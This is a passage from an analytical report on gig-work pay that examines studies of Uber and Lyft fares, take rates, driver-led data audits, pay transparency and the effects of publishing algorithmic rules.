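Drivers were probably still better off. They chose to work more hours at the new fares, and waiting for a passenger costs them less than driving one because they go more slowly or park. Passengers got their cars about 6 per cent sooner, but Hall and colleagues conclude that this did not make up for the higher price.

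When Uber instead cut fares in many cities in January 2015 and January 2016, some drivers worked less, the others became busier, and hourly earnings recovered. This limited how far Uber could lower average hourly earnings through the fare alone, and it fits the idea that drivers respond more to a lasting change than to a one-week offer. But drivers then spent more of each hour carrying passengers for about the same money, and they paid for the extra fuel and wear on their cars.

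The same process could reduce the benefit of a pay floor set per mile or per trip. If the floor attracts more drivers, they will wait longer between trips and lose some of the gain, unless the rules also cover waiting time. The effect might be smaller than in these cities, where passengers paid the whole increase, because a platform that uses upfront pricing can pay drivers more out of its own share. That would attract drivers without putting off passengers.

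### A guaranteed share at Lyft

The most recent study with company data covers a change in how Lyft divides the fare. In February 2024, Lyft guaranteed drivers in its larger markets at least 70 per cent of what their passengers paid each week, after government charges and other external fees. It also began showing them what the passenger paid and how much Lyft kept on each trip. Three months later it extended both changes nationwide. Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026), in *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, compared drivers in and around Los Angeles, using records of about 47 million rides. Lyft supplied the data but did not pay the researchers.

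Drivers covered by the new policy worked 8.6 to 33.3 per cent more hours, depending on the method of comparison. Their hourly earnings rose by 18 to 81 per cent, and Lyft's income per hour of their driving rose by 10.5 to 63.2 per cent. Li and colleagues describe the result as a win for drivers, passengers and Lyft, and suggest that such a guarantee could replace a legal minimum.

The gain in hours is more convincing than the gain in hourly earnings. The data did not show when drivers were waiting for an offer, so the study counts only the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. When Uber raised fares, longer waits offset drivers' gains, and this measure would miss that effect. The averages also count weeks without any driving as zero hourly earnings, so part of the increase in hourly earnings could come from drivers working in more weeks rather than earning more when they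 worked.

Drivers joined the policy by completing a trip in Los Angeles, so some comparisons are between people who were certainly working and people who may not have been. The lowest estimates largely avoid this problem by comparing 1,335 regular Los Angeles drivers with their own records from a year earlier, and they still show an 8.6 per cent increase in hours. In preliminary results, drivers who also used other apps responded more strongly, so some of the extra hours may have been shifted from Uber. In that case, drivers' total income rose by less than their income from Lyft.

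### Different bonuses for the same trips

The bonus data that Caldwell and Oehlsen used come closest to showing different pay for the same work. Twice a week between July and December 2017, Uber offered drivers in one large American city a lump sum for completing a set number of trips. The offers varied between drivers. Uber typically offered those with the same target one of two amounts, and Caldwell and Oehlsen found that the two groups were indistinguishable after allowing for past driving.

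The amount was therefore as good as random, and the researchers found no sign that Uber gave the smaller bonus to drivers it expected to accept less. Random differences like this may also explain what the brothers in Michigan saw. But a company can use random offers to learn how to personalise later ones. By comparing the two groups, Uber could find out how much more drivers worked for a larger bonus and which kinds of driver responded most. Caldwell and Oehlsen made this kind of comparison by sex, age and access to Lyft.

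None of these studies tests whether a platform bases its offer for a trip on the driver's past refusals. The Uber data mostly predate upfront pricing. The Lyft data are recent enough but include only trips that drivers accepted, and a test would also need the refused offers, which both companies have on record. The agreements with Uber did not let it suppress unwelcome findings, but a company can avoid them by deciding which data to share and with whom. Researchers who wanted to study upfront pay without Uber's permission had to get their records from drivers.

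## Pay audits built from workers' own records

British drivers could get their records without Uber's consent by making data access requests. Binns and colleagues worked for two years with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain and use their data. The non-profit made requests for 258 drivers, and the replies covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers knew of no earlier audit of an algorithm that used such requests on this scale, apart from a German campaign to investigate a credit-scoring formula.

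### From Uber's files to hourly pay

Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files for each driver. One listed trips and another listed payments, but no trip number linked the two, so the researchers matched them by time. They could then compare what the driver received with what the passenger paid, and they checked their reading of the fare field with drivers and passengers.

In February 2022, as Uber partly complied with the Supreme Court's ruling on drivers' status, the field that had shown the passenger's fare stopped showing it. The fare returned in February 2023, when dynamic pricing began, so the audit has no take rates for the year before dynamic pricing. Workers have a right to their data, but the company decides how to organise it. The files still have a big advantage over screenshots, because they come from Uber's own systems and include trips that a driver would never have thought to photograph.

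Binns and colleagues calculated hourly pay both with and without the time drivers spent waiting for requests, which the Supreme Court counted as work and Uber does not. Including waiting time, average inflation-adjusted pay fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. Excluding it, pay fell from £37.01 to £35.91. Drivers had to pay for fuel, insurance and the car out of these sums.

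Drivers' hourly pay fell by 14 per cent when waiting time is counted but by only 3 per cent for time spent on jobs, because drivers spent more time waiting. The figures imply that jobs took up about 60 per cent of drivers' time on the app before the change and 53 per cent after it. If that share had stayed at 60 per cent, hourly pay including waiting time would have fallen only to about £21.50. Longer waits therefore account for roughly four-fifths of the loss, and lower pay for jobs accounts for the rest.

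Dynamic pricing could have lengthened the waits by raising fares and deterring passengers. But drivers at the researchers' workshop blamed recruitment, and one spoke of "10,000 new drivers on the road". Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers. The size of the fall in pay also depends on the inflation measure. They used the retail prices index, which usually rises faster than the consumer prices index and so makes earlier pay look higher.

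The averages also mix drivers who joined and left at different times. Among 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Their average fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The paper calls this a larger drop than in the whole sample, which makes sense only if these two figures, unlike the others, are not adjusted for inflation. In that case, the real loss was well over £1.45. Drivers who joined after the change earned more, which raised the whole sample's average for the second year.

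A chart in the paper shows that the 93 drivers whose pay fell and the 21 whose pay rose earned similar amounts before dynamic pricing and increasingly different amounts afterwards. This is weaker evidence of growing inequality than it looks, because the researchers grouped drivers by whether their pay rose or fell, so the two lines would have separated even if every change had been due to chance. But chance would not have produced more than four times as many losers as winners.

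The 258 drivers, out of about 100,000 Uber drivers in Britain, volunteered through an organisation that campaigns for them, so those who had trouble with Uber were probably more likely to sign up. If falling pay led some of them to volunteer, the audit overstates the typical loss. The sample was also young, with 58 per cent under 40 compared with 32 per cent of London's private-hire drivers. These biases matter less for the evidence on how Uber divides fares. Uber used to take exactly 25 per cent of each fare and now takes a share that varies from trip to trip, which no change in traffic or recruitment could have caused.

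### How a steady 25 per cent can hide a larger cut

When British media reported that Uber had taken as much as 47 per cent of a fare, a spokesman replied that this was not true over a whole week and that the company's take rate had been stable for years. Drivers disagreed, and one told the workshop about a passenger who had paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32.

The audit supports both accounts. After the change, Uber's mean take rate was still 25 per cent, but the median was 29 per cent, and fewer than half of the drivers still averaged 75 per cent of the fare or more. On some trips, Uber took more than half. On others, it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid, and these losses pulled the mean down. Five imaginary trips show how this works:

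| Passenger pays | Driver gets | Uber keeps | Uber's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | £11.00 | −£1.00 | −10% |
| £10 | £7.10 | £2.90 | 29% |
| £20 | £14.20 | £5.80 | 29% |
| £30 | £19.50 | £10.50 | 35% |
| £50 | £29.00 | £21.00 | 42% |

The mean of the five percentages is 25 and the median is 29. The driver earns less than under the old commission on four of the five trips. Uber keeps £39.20 of the £120 that passengers paid, or 33 per cent, which is higher than the mean because the mean gives a £10 trip as much weight as a £50 one. The mean can therefore stay steady while Uber's share of the money grows, if Uber takes its highest percentages from the most expensive trips.

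Binns and colleagues found signs of this pattern. They calculated how much Uber kept, after paying the driver, from each hour a driver spent on jobs. This surplus averaged £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022, and £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024, an increase of 38 per cent. Uber has other costs to pay from the surplus, so it isn't profit. Binns and colleagues don't mention adjusting these figures for inflation. British consumer prices rose by about a fifth between the middle of the first period and the middle of the second, which could account for around half the increase.

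The estimate of Uber's share also depends on how discounts are treated. Suppose Uber prices a trip at £20, gives the passenger £2 off and pays the driver £14. The audit uses the full price, because it takes that to be Uber's real valuation of the trip, and so puts Uber's share at 30 per cent. But Uber received £18 and kept £4, which is 22 per cent. Uber subtracts discounts and third-party fees when calculating the weekly averages it shows drivers, so those averages are lower than the audit's figures.

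In the University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing* (2025), Binns made the stronger claim that drivers earn less per minute when customers pay more. The chart behind this claim groups trips by Uber's share of the fare rather than by fare. That share is high when the fare is high or the driver's pay is low, so the trips with the highest shares will tend to combine high fares with low pay even if fares and pay are unrelated. The chart fits the more modest conclusion that drivers no longer get a fixed proportion of a high fare.

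### Predicting this year's pay from last year's trips

Drivers also complained that they could no longer tell what a trip would pay. To test this, Binns and colleagues trained a linear regression, a formula that adds up the separate effects of many factors, on one year's trips. They then used it to predict the pay for trips in another year from more than 60 variables, including distance, duration and time of day. Their measure of accuracy was R squared:

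R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from average pay)

A score of 1 means perfect predictions. A model that predicts the average for every trip scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

| Model trained on | Score on 2023 trips | Score on 2024 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 2017 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 2018 | −9.89 | 0.63 |
| 2019 | −0.74 | 0.83 |
| 2020 | −5.63 | 0.71 |
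| 2021 | −20.14 | 0.43 |
| 2022 | −54.02 | −0.22 |
| 2023 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The model trained on 2022 data failed completely on 2023 data, while the one trained on 2023 data did well on 2024 data. Binns and colleagues conclude that what drivers had learned over the years may no longer have helped them after the change, though they could gradually learn the new pattern if the system then stayed the same.

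The score of −54 is too low to be a plausible measure of what drivers lost. It means the model's squared errors were 55 times as large as those from predicting the average every time. If pay typically differed from the average by £8, the model's typical error would be about £59. No experienced driver would expect a £12 trip to pay £71. The model may have relied on a variable that changed its meaning, or a few records with extreme values may have made the score much worse, since squaring magnifies large errors. The fare field is an obvious candidate for the changed variable, if it was one of the 60 variables. But a model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022, even though the field had already changed by then, so that change can't be the whole explanation.

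The older models' results are also hard to reconcile with a complete break. In 2017, Uber still paid by distance and time, yet a model trained on that year predicted 2023 and 2024 well. This contradicts the paper's statement that data from before 2022 consistently predict those years poorly. Every model in the table trained on data from before 2023 did better on 2024 than on 2023, although Uber used dynamic pricing throughout 2024 and for only part of 2023. Models had failed similarly before dynamic pricing. For example, the 2019 model scored slightly below zero on 2020, while the 2017 model scored 0.87.

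By this measure, pay was no less predictable once the new system had settled. When Binns and colleagues trained and tested a model on the same year, it scored 0.89 both in 2018, under the old system, and in 2024. However, a model can score highly and still make errors that matter to drivers. Much of the variation in pay comes from trip length, so even a crude rule that longer trips pay more will score fairly well. If pay typically varies by £8, a model with a score of 0.89 is still typically wrong by about £2.65, which can be the difference between a good offer and a bad one. Vladimir used to calculate his pay to the penny, and this test can hardly detect the loss of that precision.

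Drivers who see a trip's pay upfront need to know what they will be offered next if they refuse. They can't learn this from a model of pay for completed trips, which only predicts the pay they can already see.

### American receipts and tax forms

Len Sherman of Columbia Business School has used American drivers' records to study Uber's take rate over a longer period. GigU's *The Algorithm Scandal Behind Uber's $4+ Billion Cash Grab* summarises his first such study, which covered more than 24,000 trips. Uber priced 86 per cent of the trips in 2019 within the normal range for their distance and duration, but only 22 per cent of those in 2024. Ocampo's *Unpacking Uber & Lyft’s Predatory ‘Take Rates’* (2025) reports from the same study that Uber's take rate rose from about 32 per cent when upfront pricing began to 42 per cent by the end of 2024.

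Sherman's second study, from June 2026, follows three drivers in Dallas, Miami and Tampa over nine years and about 50,000 trips. Business Insider's *Uber’s Take Rate Surpasses 50%, Affecting Driver Income* (2026) reports that Uber kept no more than 20 per cent of their fares a decade ago but has kept more than half in some cities this year. Driver pay began to fall behind fares in 2019, when Uber cut its payments to drivers, and the gap widened sharply in 2022 with upfront pricing.

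Records of fifty thousand trips can show precisely how Uber divided these three drivers' fares, but not how typical the drivers are. Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation* (2026) notes that each had driven in the same city for at least five years and mainly did standard and mid-priced trips. All three used GigU, an app that advises drivers which trips to take, and the company introduced them to Sherman. GigU promotes Sherman's findings as proof that drivers need its product. Still, the same break appeared in all three records, though the drivers worked in different markets and started at different times.

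Tax summaries make it easier to study more workers. Each year, Uber sends drivers a summary of how much their passengers paid in total and how much the drivers received. Drivers Union's *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025) uses summaries from 347 drivers, covering 1.41 million trips from 2019 to 2024, to calculate the difference between the two amounts. The difference rose from $4.69 per trip to $13.06, or 35 per cent of the average fare in 2024. Because this method uses totals, it does not require matching payments to individual trips to measure the share of passengers' payments that drivers do not receive.

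The union emphasises that Uber's take per trip rose by 178 per cent. Some of that could reflect inflation or longer trips, and drivers' pay per trip also rose, though less than half as fast. Uber's share must therefore have been about 27 per cent or less in 2019 and risen by at least eight percentage points since. Drivers Union published the analysis while campaigning to limit fares to 20 per cent above driver pay. Uber had blamed its high Seattle prices on the legal minimum pay for drivers there.

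For Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026), journalists compared the rider's and driver's receipts for the same trip. Volunteers in Portland, Oregon, requested rides and travelled with drivers who belonged to a local union. Uber and Lyft kept between 43 and 49.5 per cent of the fares. On six trips, one driver, Mohamed Drissi, received $66.73, Uber kept $58.41, and the city and the airport received $16.66.

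Uber objected in its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) that the passengers and drivers in the study had been only a few feet apart. Uber sets the passenger's price before it finds a driver but pays the driver partly for the distance to the pickup, so it keeps more of the fare than usual when the driver is nearby. The objection is reasonable, but short pickup distances probably explain little of the result. Princeton University's Workers' Algorithm Observatory analysed ride-hailing data from Oregon for Consumer Reports and found average take rates of 44 per cent for Uber and 52 per cent for Lyft.

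Researchers have also built tools that let workers pool their records as they work. Binns and colleagues mention FairFare, which collects American drivers' data to estimate take rates, and the Shipt Calculator, which tracks Shipt workers' pay and partly inspired their own audit. The Shipt project found that a new pay algorithm affected workers unequally, as dynamic pricing did in Britain. Neither a single worker's records nor an average for the whole workforce would have shown this.

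### What counts as Uber's share

Uber puts its American take rate at around 20 per cent, less than half of what Sherman and Consumer Reports found. Most of the disagreement is about what to subtract. Suppose a passenger pays $100, of which $50 goes to the driver, $8 to government fees and $22 to insurance, leaving $20. Counting everything the driver doesn't get gives a take rate of 50 per cent. Leaving out government fees makes it $42 out of $92, or 46 per cent. Uber also leaves out insurance and counts only the remaining $20, which is 20 per cent of the full $100.

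Uber argues that it doesn't keep the money it spends on insurance, because states require it to insure each trip. By its own figures, insurance took 14 per cent of the average fare in Colorado and 31 per cent in California in December 2025. Experts consulted by Consumer Reports replied that insurance is an ordinary business expense, which companies shouldn't exclude. Drivers also pay for fuel, repairs and their own insurance, and nobody subtracts those costs before calculating their share. Uber's definition, which excludes insurance, helps in judging whether the company is making more from each fare, while the broader one shows how much of the passenger's money reaches the driver. If insurance becomes more expensive, the driver's share can fall without Uber gaining anything.

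But insurance doesn't seem to account for the whole gap. Sherman's three drivers worked in Texas and Florida, where Uber says insurance takes 15 and 17 per cent of the average fare. Subtracting that from 50 per cent leaves at least 33 per cent, well above 20 per cent. Tolls and government fees could explain some of the difference, and these three drivers' fares may differ from the state averages.

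Drivers can't easily check the deduction. Uber says in its explanation of the service fee that drivers' weekly statements show how much goes to "commercial auto insurance and other operational expenses", combining two kinds of cost on one line. According to Jalopnik, Uber also says this amount is not specifically tied to each trip's insurance cost. Levi Spires, a driver in New York state, found that it varied considerably between nearly identical trips. On one weekly statement that Ocampo reproduces, the driver got 45 per cent, Uber reported keeping 17 per cent, and the other 38 per cent went to taxes and operating expenses. Ocampo supports a legal cap on take rates and may have picked a striking example, but the statement shows how much the definition of a take rate can matter.

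Drivers' pay can rise even when the take rate does. Gridwise, an app that compiles drivers' records, found that Uber and Lyft prices in America rose by 9.6 per cent in 2025 and drivers' hourly pay by 3.6 per cent, as Consumer Reports notes. Inflation was 2.7 per cent, so drivers gained slightly in real terms. The year before, the average Uber driver's weekly earnings fell from $531 to $513, according to Gridwise figures that Ocampo cites. Both comparisons could partly reflect changes in which drivers use Gridwise.

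### The same trip, a different driver

To test for personalised pay, researchers have to compare what different drivers are paid for the same trip, because a high take rate isn't evidence that pay is personalised.

In 2024, Eric Gardner of the media organisation More Perfect Union ran a test with seven drivers, who compared the offers they received at the same time. Gardner and Quigley recall that the drivers saw different pay for the same rides and that Uber said they had got it wrong. Uber has also denied the practice in general. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Fortune (2026), a spokesman said, "Uber does not personalize fares for drivers or riders." The company attributes fare differences to conditions that change every few seconds, such as demand, traffic and the number of drivers nearby.

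Other parts of Uber's pricing could also produce different offers without personalisation. Phones lying side by side can report slightly different locations, which changes the estimated route. In one market, Uber told drivers that its variable service fee would usually be lower for long pickups and higher in areas with many drivers and few requests. But these factors should be nearly equal for drivers in the same place at the same moment, and any small differences should favour one driver as often as another.

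Repeating the comparison would therefore reveal more, as with the brothers in Michigan. If only chance separated seven drivers, the one who got the lowest offer first would have about a one in 2,400 chance of also getting it the next four times. To link such a run to reservation pay, researchers would still need to show that the drivers who accept the most low offers later receive the lowest ones.

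The British audit offers only an ambiguous hint about whether Uber lowered its offers to drivers who were more willing to accept them. Drivers whose hourly pay held up after dynamic pricing tended to accept slightly more of their offers, and one might expect the opposite if Uber had been doing this. But drivers who accept more offers also wait less, so their hourly pay could rise even if each trip paid them less.

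Khosrowshahi told investors in 2024 that Uber would focus on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", which seems to conflict with the company's denial. But Uber could be personalising only the choice of trips, for example by sending more airport trips to a driver who likes them, at the same pay that anyone else would get.

Consumer Reports ran a similar but much larger test of passenger prices. Across 30 routes, 174 volunteers checked prices at nearly the same time, and the median gap between the lowest and highest groups of prices was 42.4 per cent. Uber objected that the screenshots were accurate only to the minute while its prices change within seconds. It added that more than 80 per cent of the undiscounted fares in the data it had seen were within 5 per cent of the median. Both findings can be true, since a few extreme prices or large discounts can create a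 wide gap. In Atlanta, 37 people checked the same Lyft route within one minute. Their starting fares were mostly about $13 or $15, but discounts lowered one to $2.28.

Uber and Lyft acknowledge personalising discounts but deny personalising the underlying fare, and Consumer Reports doesn't dispute the denial. The distinction could also matter for drivers, because their bonuses can differ even when their fares don't, as happened at Uber in 2017.

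Larger trials with drivers would put participants at some risk. On 16 June 2026, Uber said that it could not match the anonymised data from Consumer Reports with its own records. On 25 June, it told Consumer Reports that it had used the data to re-identify the volunteers, and it pointed out three errors. In one, a volunteer had checked the price of rides booked in advance. Removing those prices reduced the median gap from 49.8 to 42.4 per cent, so Uber's check made the study more accurate. Passengers have little to fear from being identified, but drivers who take part in an audit may depend on Uber for a living. Binns and colleagues considered the danger of retaliation before they began, and replaced the drivers' identification numbers with codes that even the researchers could not reverse.

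## What changed when workers were told more

Pay audits show drivers how a platform divided the fares from past trips. But information can raise pay only if workers can act on it, for example by refusing a job, choosing another employer or asking for more. Some of the clearest evidence comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where employers post small tasks, such as copying prices from a receipt, often for a few cents each.

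### Ratings for employers

*Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov, 2020) describes Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor market where employers could keep finished work and refuse to pay for it. Workers could not appeal, and each refusal lowered the approval rate that determined which other tasks they could do. Amazon gave them no way to rate employers, so many used Turkopticon, a volunteer-run browser add-on that shows other workers' ratings beside each task.

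Benson and colleagues created 36 employer accounts and gave 12 of them good ratings on Turkopticon, 12 bad ratings and 12 none. The accounts took turns posting the same 20-cent task, an hour at a time, over three days. Employers with good ratings received work 84 per cent faster than those with bad ratings, and unrated employers received it 36 per cent faster. The quality of the work was about the same in all three groups. These figures leave out the last 12 hours, because a worker noticed the similarities between the accounts and posted a list of them on Reddit. The researchers estimate that a badly rated employer would have to pay almost three times as much to recruit as quickly as a well-rated one.

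A second experiment tested whether the ratings were useful to workers. One research assistant picked tasks from employers with different ratings, and another did the tasks without knowing the ratings. The advertised pay per task was the same on average, but the second assistant's effective wage was 40 per cent higher with well-rated employers than with badly rated ones. The well-rated employers' tasks took less time, and those employers were less likely to refuse payment.

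When Turkopticon's servers crashed, as they did from time to time, well-rated employers that had previously posted little work lost workers, while better-known employers with good ratings gained them. Badly rated employers were largely unaffected, probably because the people who worked for them didn't use Turkopticon. About 55 per cent of people looking for tasks used it.

Workers on Mechanical Turk saw the ratings before choosing a task and had many other employers available, whereas an Uber driver who learns that the company pays badly may have only Lyft as an alternative. The 40 per cent is also what one worker gains by choosing well. The gain would be smaller if everyone did the same, because good employers post a limited number of tasks. For average pay to rise, bad employers would have to treat workers better or lose business to good ones, and the experiments did not measure either.

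### Why visible pay can mean lower pay

Workers can also learn what their colleagues earn. This should help those who discover they are underpaid, but Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson (2021) argue in *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency* that it also makes employers bargain harder.

Suppose ten people do the same job for $20 an hour, and each is worth $30 an hour to the employer. One of them gets a better offer elsewhere and asks for $24. If pay is secret, the employer agrees, because the raise costs $4 an hour and losing the worker would cost $10. If everyone can see everyone else's pay, the other nine will ask for $24 too, and agreeing to the first request will cost $40 an hour. The employer does better to refuse and risk losing one worker. Workers who expect a refusal have less reason to ask, so everyone stays on $20. Pay is more equal than it would have been under secrecy, but the average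 is $20 instead of $20.40.

The employer in this example could have afforded the first raise. Microeconomic Insights' *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency* explains that transparency makes the employer's refusal credible, because the worker knows that one raise would lead to many others.

Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson tested the theory on American state laws that protect workers' right to ask about colleagues' salaries. Wages fell by about 2 per cent overall, and by less where workers had little individual bargaining power. *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency in a Simple Labor Market* (Pakzad-Hurson and Cullen, 2019), an earlier study of online markets for low-skill temporary jobs, found that transparency made wages lower but more equal. In a field experiment, transparency raised employers' profits by 27 per cent. Employers also hired more people.

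Pay transparency laws in other countries have also narrowed pay gaps without necessarily raising pay. According to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do pay transparency laws raise wages?* (2023), salary disclosure in Canada reduced the gender pay gap among university professors by 20 to 30 per cent. A Danish law reduced the gap by 13 per cent, but only by holding back men's wages.

Drivers can't negotiate the pay for a trip, so this mechanism probably matters little to them. Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson predict only a muted effect where employers post wages and workers take them or leave them. Visible pay could even help drivers if a platform were personalising its offers, because those who saw others getting more for the same trip might refuse or leave, and the platform might have to go back to a single rate. There is no known test of this on a real platform.

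### California's year of choice

In 2020, Uber gave its California drivers more information about rides and more freedom to act on it. Fortune (2020) reported that Uber was responding to a new state law that aimed to reclassify gig workers as employees. The company let drivers quickly see what they would earn on each ride and stopped penalizing them for refusing rides. Drivers could also see the destination before accepting and set their own prices, at up to five times Uber's base fare.

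In *Uber reneges on the 'flexibility' it gave drivers to win their support* (Hiltzik, 2021), Nicole Moore of Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' association, says that seeing the destination let a driver who had waited three hours at the airport tell whether the ride would take three minutes or 40. Many drivers became very selective. Uber said that a third of drivers refused more than 80 per cent of their requests, according to Fox Business' *Uber considers ending fare-setting policy for California drivers*.

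Setting their own prices helped drivers less. Uber reported that when passengers were matched with a driver charging more than the base fare, 80 per cent declined and did not request another Uber ride. Vice describes how drivers at Sacramento airport tried as a group to charge double, but other drivers undercut them. Drivers could now set prices, but they lacked Uber's knowledge of what passengers would pay.

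Uber withdrew the price-setting feature in April 2021, and in May it began restricting advance trip details to drivers who accepted enough requests. Its stated reason was reliability, since pickups took longer and passengers' cancellations had risen by 117 per cent over the year. But Uber also had less need for the features after November 2020, when Californians approved Proposition 22, a measure the gig companies sponsored to keep their drivers as independent contractors. The San Francisco Chronicle, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Uber May Stop Letting Drivers See Destinations and Name Prices in California*, noted that Uber had argued in court that seeing destinations and setting prices showed that drivers were independent. Both explanations could be true, since the features may have hurt reliability from the start and Uber may have accepted that only while they helped its legal case.

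Uber's figures don't show how much of the disruption came from telling drivers more. During the same period, Uber was showing California passengers a price range instead of a fixed price in advance, a change it said substantially reduced requests. Drivers were also scarce as the pandemic eased.

The effect on drivers' pay is unknown. Uber's announcement did not compare what drivers earned with and without the features. Comparing pay before and after the withdrawal would not isolate their effect either, because drivers told Hiltzik that Uber had also cut the rate for trips from the Los Angeles and San Diego airports, from about 60 cents a mile to 32.

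When most drivers refuse a certain kind of trip, it probably pays too little for the time it takes. A platform can raise the pay, hide the details that lead drivers to refuse, or penalize refusals. In California, Uber hid details from the drivers who refused most often. Elsewhere, upfront fares let Uber show the destination and adjust the pay for each trip.

### Learning what the passenger paid

Other disclosures come after the work is done and tell drivers how the platform divided the fare. For example, around the end of 2024 Uber began showing British drivers the average share of fares it kept each week. A driver who learns that Uber kept 29 per cent last week can't tell from that figure which trips had the highest take rates or what the next trip will pay. No known study has measured whether these averages changed drivers' pay or choices. The audit by Binns and colleagues can't answer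 the question because its trip data end in 2024.

Since February 2025, a 2024 Colorado law has required ride-hailing companies to tell drivers what the passenger paid and what the driver received for each trip. This lets drivers check individual trips instead of relying on an average. No known published study has measured the law's effect on pay.

Telling drivers what the passenger pays would probably have only a small direct effect. A driver deciding whether to take a £12 trip has to compare it with the other trips that might come along. Whether the passenger is paying £16 or £30 doesn't change what the trip costs the driver or what the next offer will be. Knowing how often better offers appear would be more useful, as in the earlier waiting example. However, drivers who learn that the platform kept more than they thought may switch apps or campaign for a limit on its share, as Drivers Union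 did in Seattle.

In 2024, Lyft began showing drivers how it divided each fare and, at the same time, guaranteed them a minimum share. Li and colleagues found an increase in working hours, but it could have come from the information, the guarantee or both.

Information about the fare also leaves out how the platform assigns work, which can affect drivers' income just as much. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026) simulates a city where a platform pays idle drivers to move to other areas. When all drivers complied, two policies for choosing these moves gave the platform almost the same profit, about $136,500 a day, but drivers averaged $592 a day under the first and $520 under the second. The lowest-earning tenth of drivers made less than $513 under the first policy and less than $284 under the second. A driver who saw only passengers' payments and Lyft-style percentages could hardly tell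 which policy was in use.

### Would drivers game a published rule?

Platforms often defend secrecy by arguing that people exploit rules they understand, and some do. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out how a digital lender approved loans, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. The Amazon warehouse workers' scanning tricks were a milder case.

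Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. They try to design a rule that sorts people by their behaviour and still works when people know the rule and can, with some effort, change their behaviour.

For example, a delivery platform might want to pay a weekly bonus of £10 to reliable couriers. Its records show that reliable couriers start on time five days a week and unreliable ones only two, so it pays the bonus to anyone who starts on time at least four days a week, but keeps this rule secret. Then it publishes the rule. If each extra punctual start costs an unreliable courier £4 in time and effort, two more cost £8 and earn £10. Everyone now qualifies, and the platform can no longer use the bonus to identify reliable couriers.

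The platform can solve this without going back to secrecy by requiring five punctual days. An unreliable courier would have to spend £12 to earn £10, while reliable couriers already qualify. But this depends on how easy punctuality is to fake. If a courier could appear punctual by opening the app in bed, for £1 each time, even a seven-day requirement would be worth meeting. The platform would then need a measure that is harder to fake, such as the time of the first pickup.

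Björkegren and colleagues developed a way to design such rules when many kinds of behaviour count. Suppose a rule pays *b* for each unit of some behaviour, and changing that behaviour by *d* units costs the person ½*cd*², where *c* is smaller for behaviours that are easier to change. The person's gain is *bd* − ½*cd*², which is greatest when *d* = *b*/*c*. The usual method fits the payments to how people behave naturally, while the new method fits them to how people will behave once the payments apply.

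Some people can change their behaviour more easily than others, so the measure starts to reflect skill at gaming it as well as the quality it was meant to detect. If everyone changed by the same amount, the platform could allow for it.

The researchers tested their method with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya, where lenders use phone records to judge borrowers. Participants installed an app that tracked their calls, texts and other phone use. The researchers first paid them to change particular behaviours, such as how many texts they sent, to find out how easily people could change them. They then offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app classified them, based on their phone use, as having a certain characteristic, such as a high income.

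Some participants knew only what the app was designed to predict. Others also saw the formula in plain language and had a calculator that showed how different behaviour would affect their pay. In an example from the experiment's 2026 appendix, pay starts at 200 shillings, falls by one shilling for every ten texts sent and rises by five for every ten calls made.

In the income test, the standard rule deducted about 0.4 cents for each text sent, because people with higher incomes tended to send fewer. The researchers estimated *c* for texts at 0.035, so the formula *b*/*c* implies that a typical person would send about 11 fewer texts a week. The new rule deducted only about 0.1 cents, which implies about three fewer texts a week. It changed the payment for calls, which are harder to manipulate, much less.

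Across all the characteristics tested, the standard rule's payments had a typical error of $3.78 when participants didn't know the formula. When they did, the error rose by 23 per cent, to $4.64. With the new rule, the error was $4.13 when participants knew the formula, 9.3 per cent higher than with the standard rule kept secret. Disclosure therefore still made payments less accurate, but the new rule cut the increase in error by more than half. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the study, put the remaining increase at about 8 per cent.

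The results don't show that every platform could publish its rules with so little loss of accuracy. In the income test alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules could have been due to chance. Phone use also predicted income poorly, accounting for less than 3 per cent of the variation among participants. A fraud detector might lose much more accuracy if its rules became public, and a platform would need to know how easily people could fake each signal.

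People tried to influence the result even when the formula was secret. When participants knew the goal but not the formula, 61 per cent of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the wrong direction for increasing their earnings, compared with about 26 per cent when they knew the formula. Many of these estimates were imprecise, but the pattern resembles the guesswork of freelancers with hidden scores.

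The gaming argument also applies better to some secrets than others. Thieves can avoid detection if a platform publishes how it detects stolen accounts, but publishing a driving score that rewards gentle braking may lead drivers to brake more gently, which benefits passengers. Björkegren and colleagues leave cases like the driving score out of their model because the change in behaviour improves the outcome itself. Showing drivers a trip's destination gives them even less to fake. California drivers who refused short trips were not deceiving Uber, though their refusals could still make passengers wait longer.

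### A pay floor that needs no explanation

Drivers can benefit from a pay floor without understanding the algorithm that sets their pay. Since February 2019, New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission has required Uber and Lyft to pay drivers at least a minimum amount for each trip. The companies can calculate pay however they like above that minimum.

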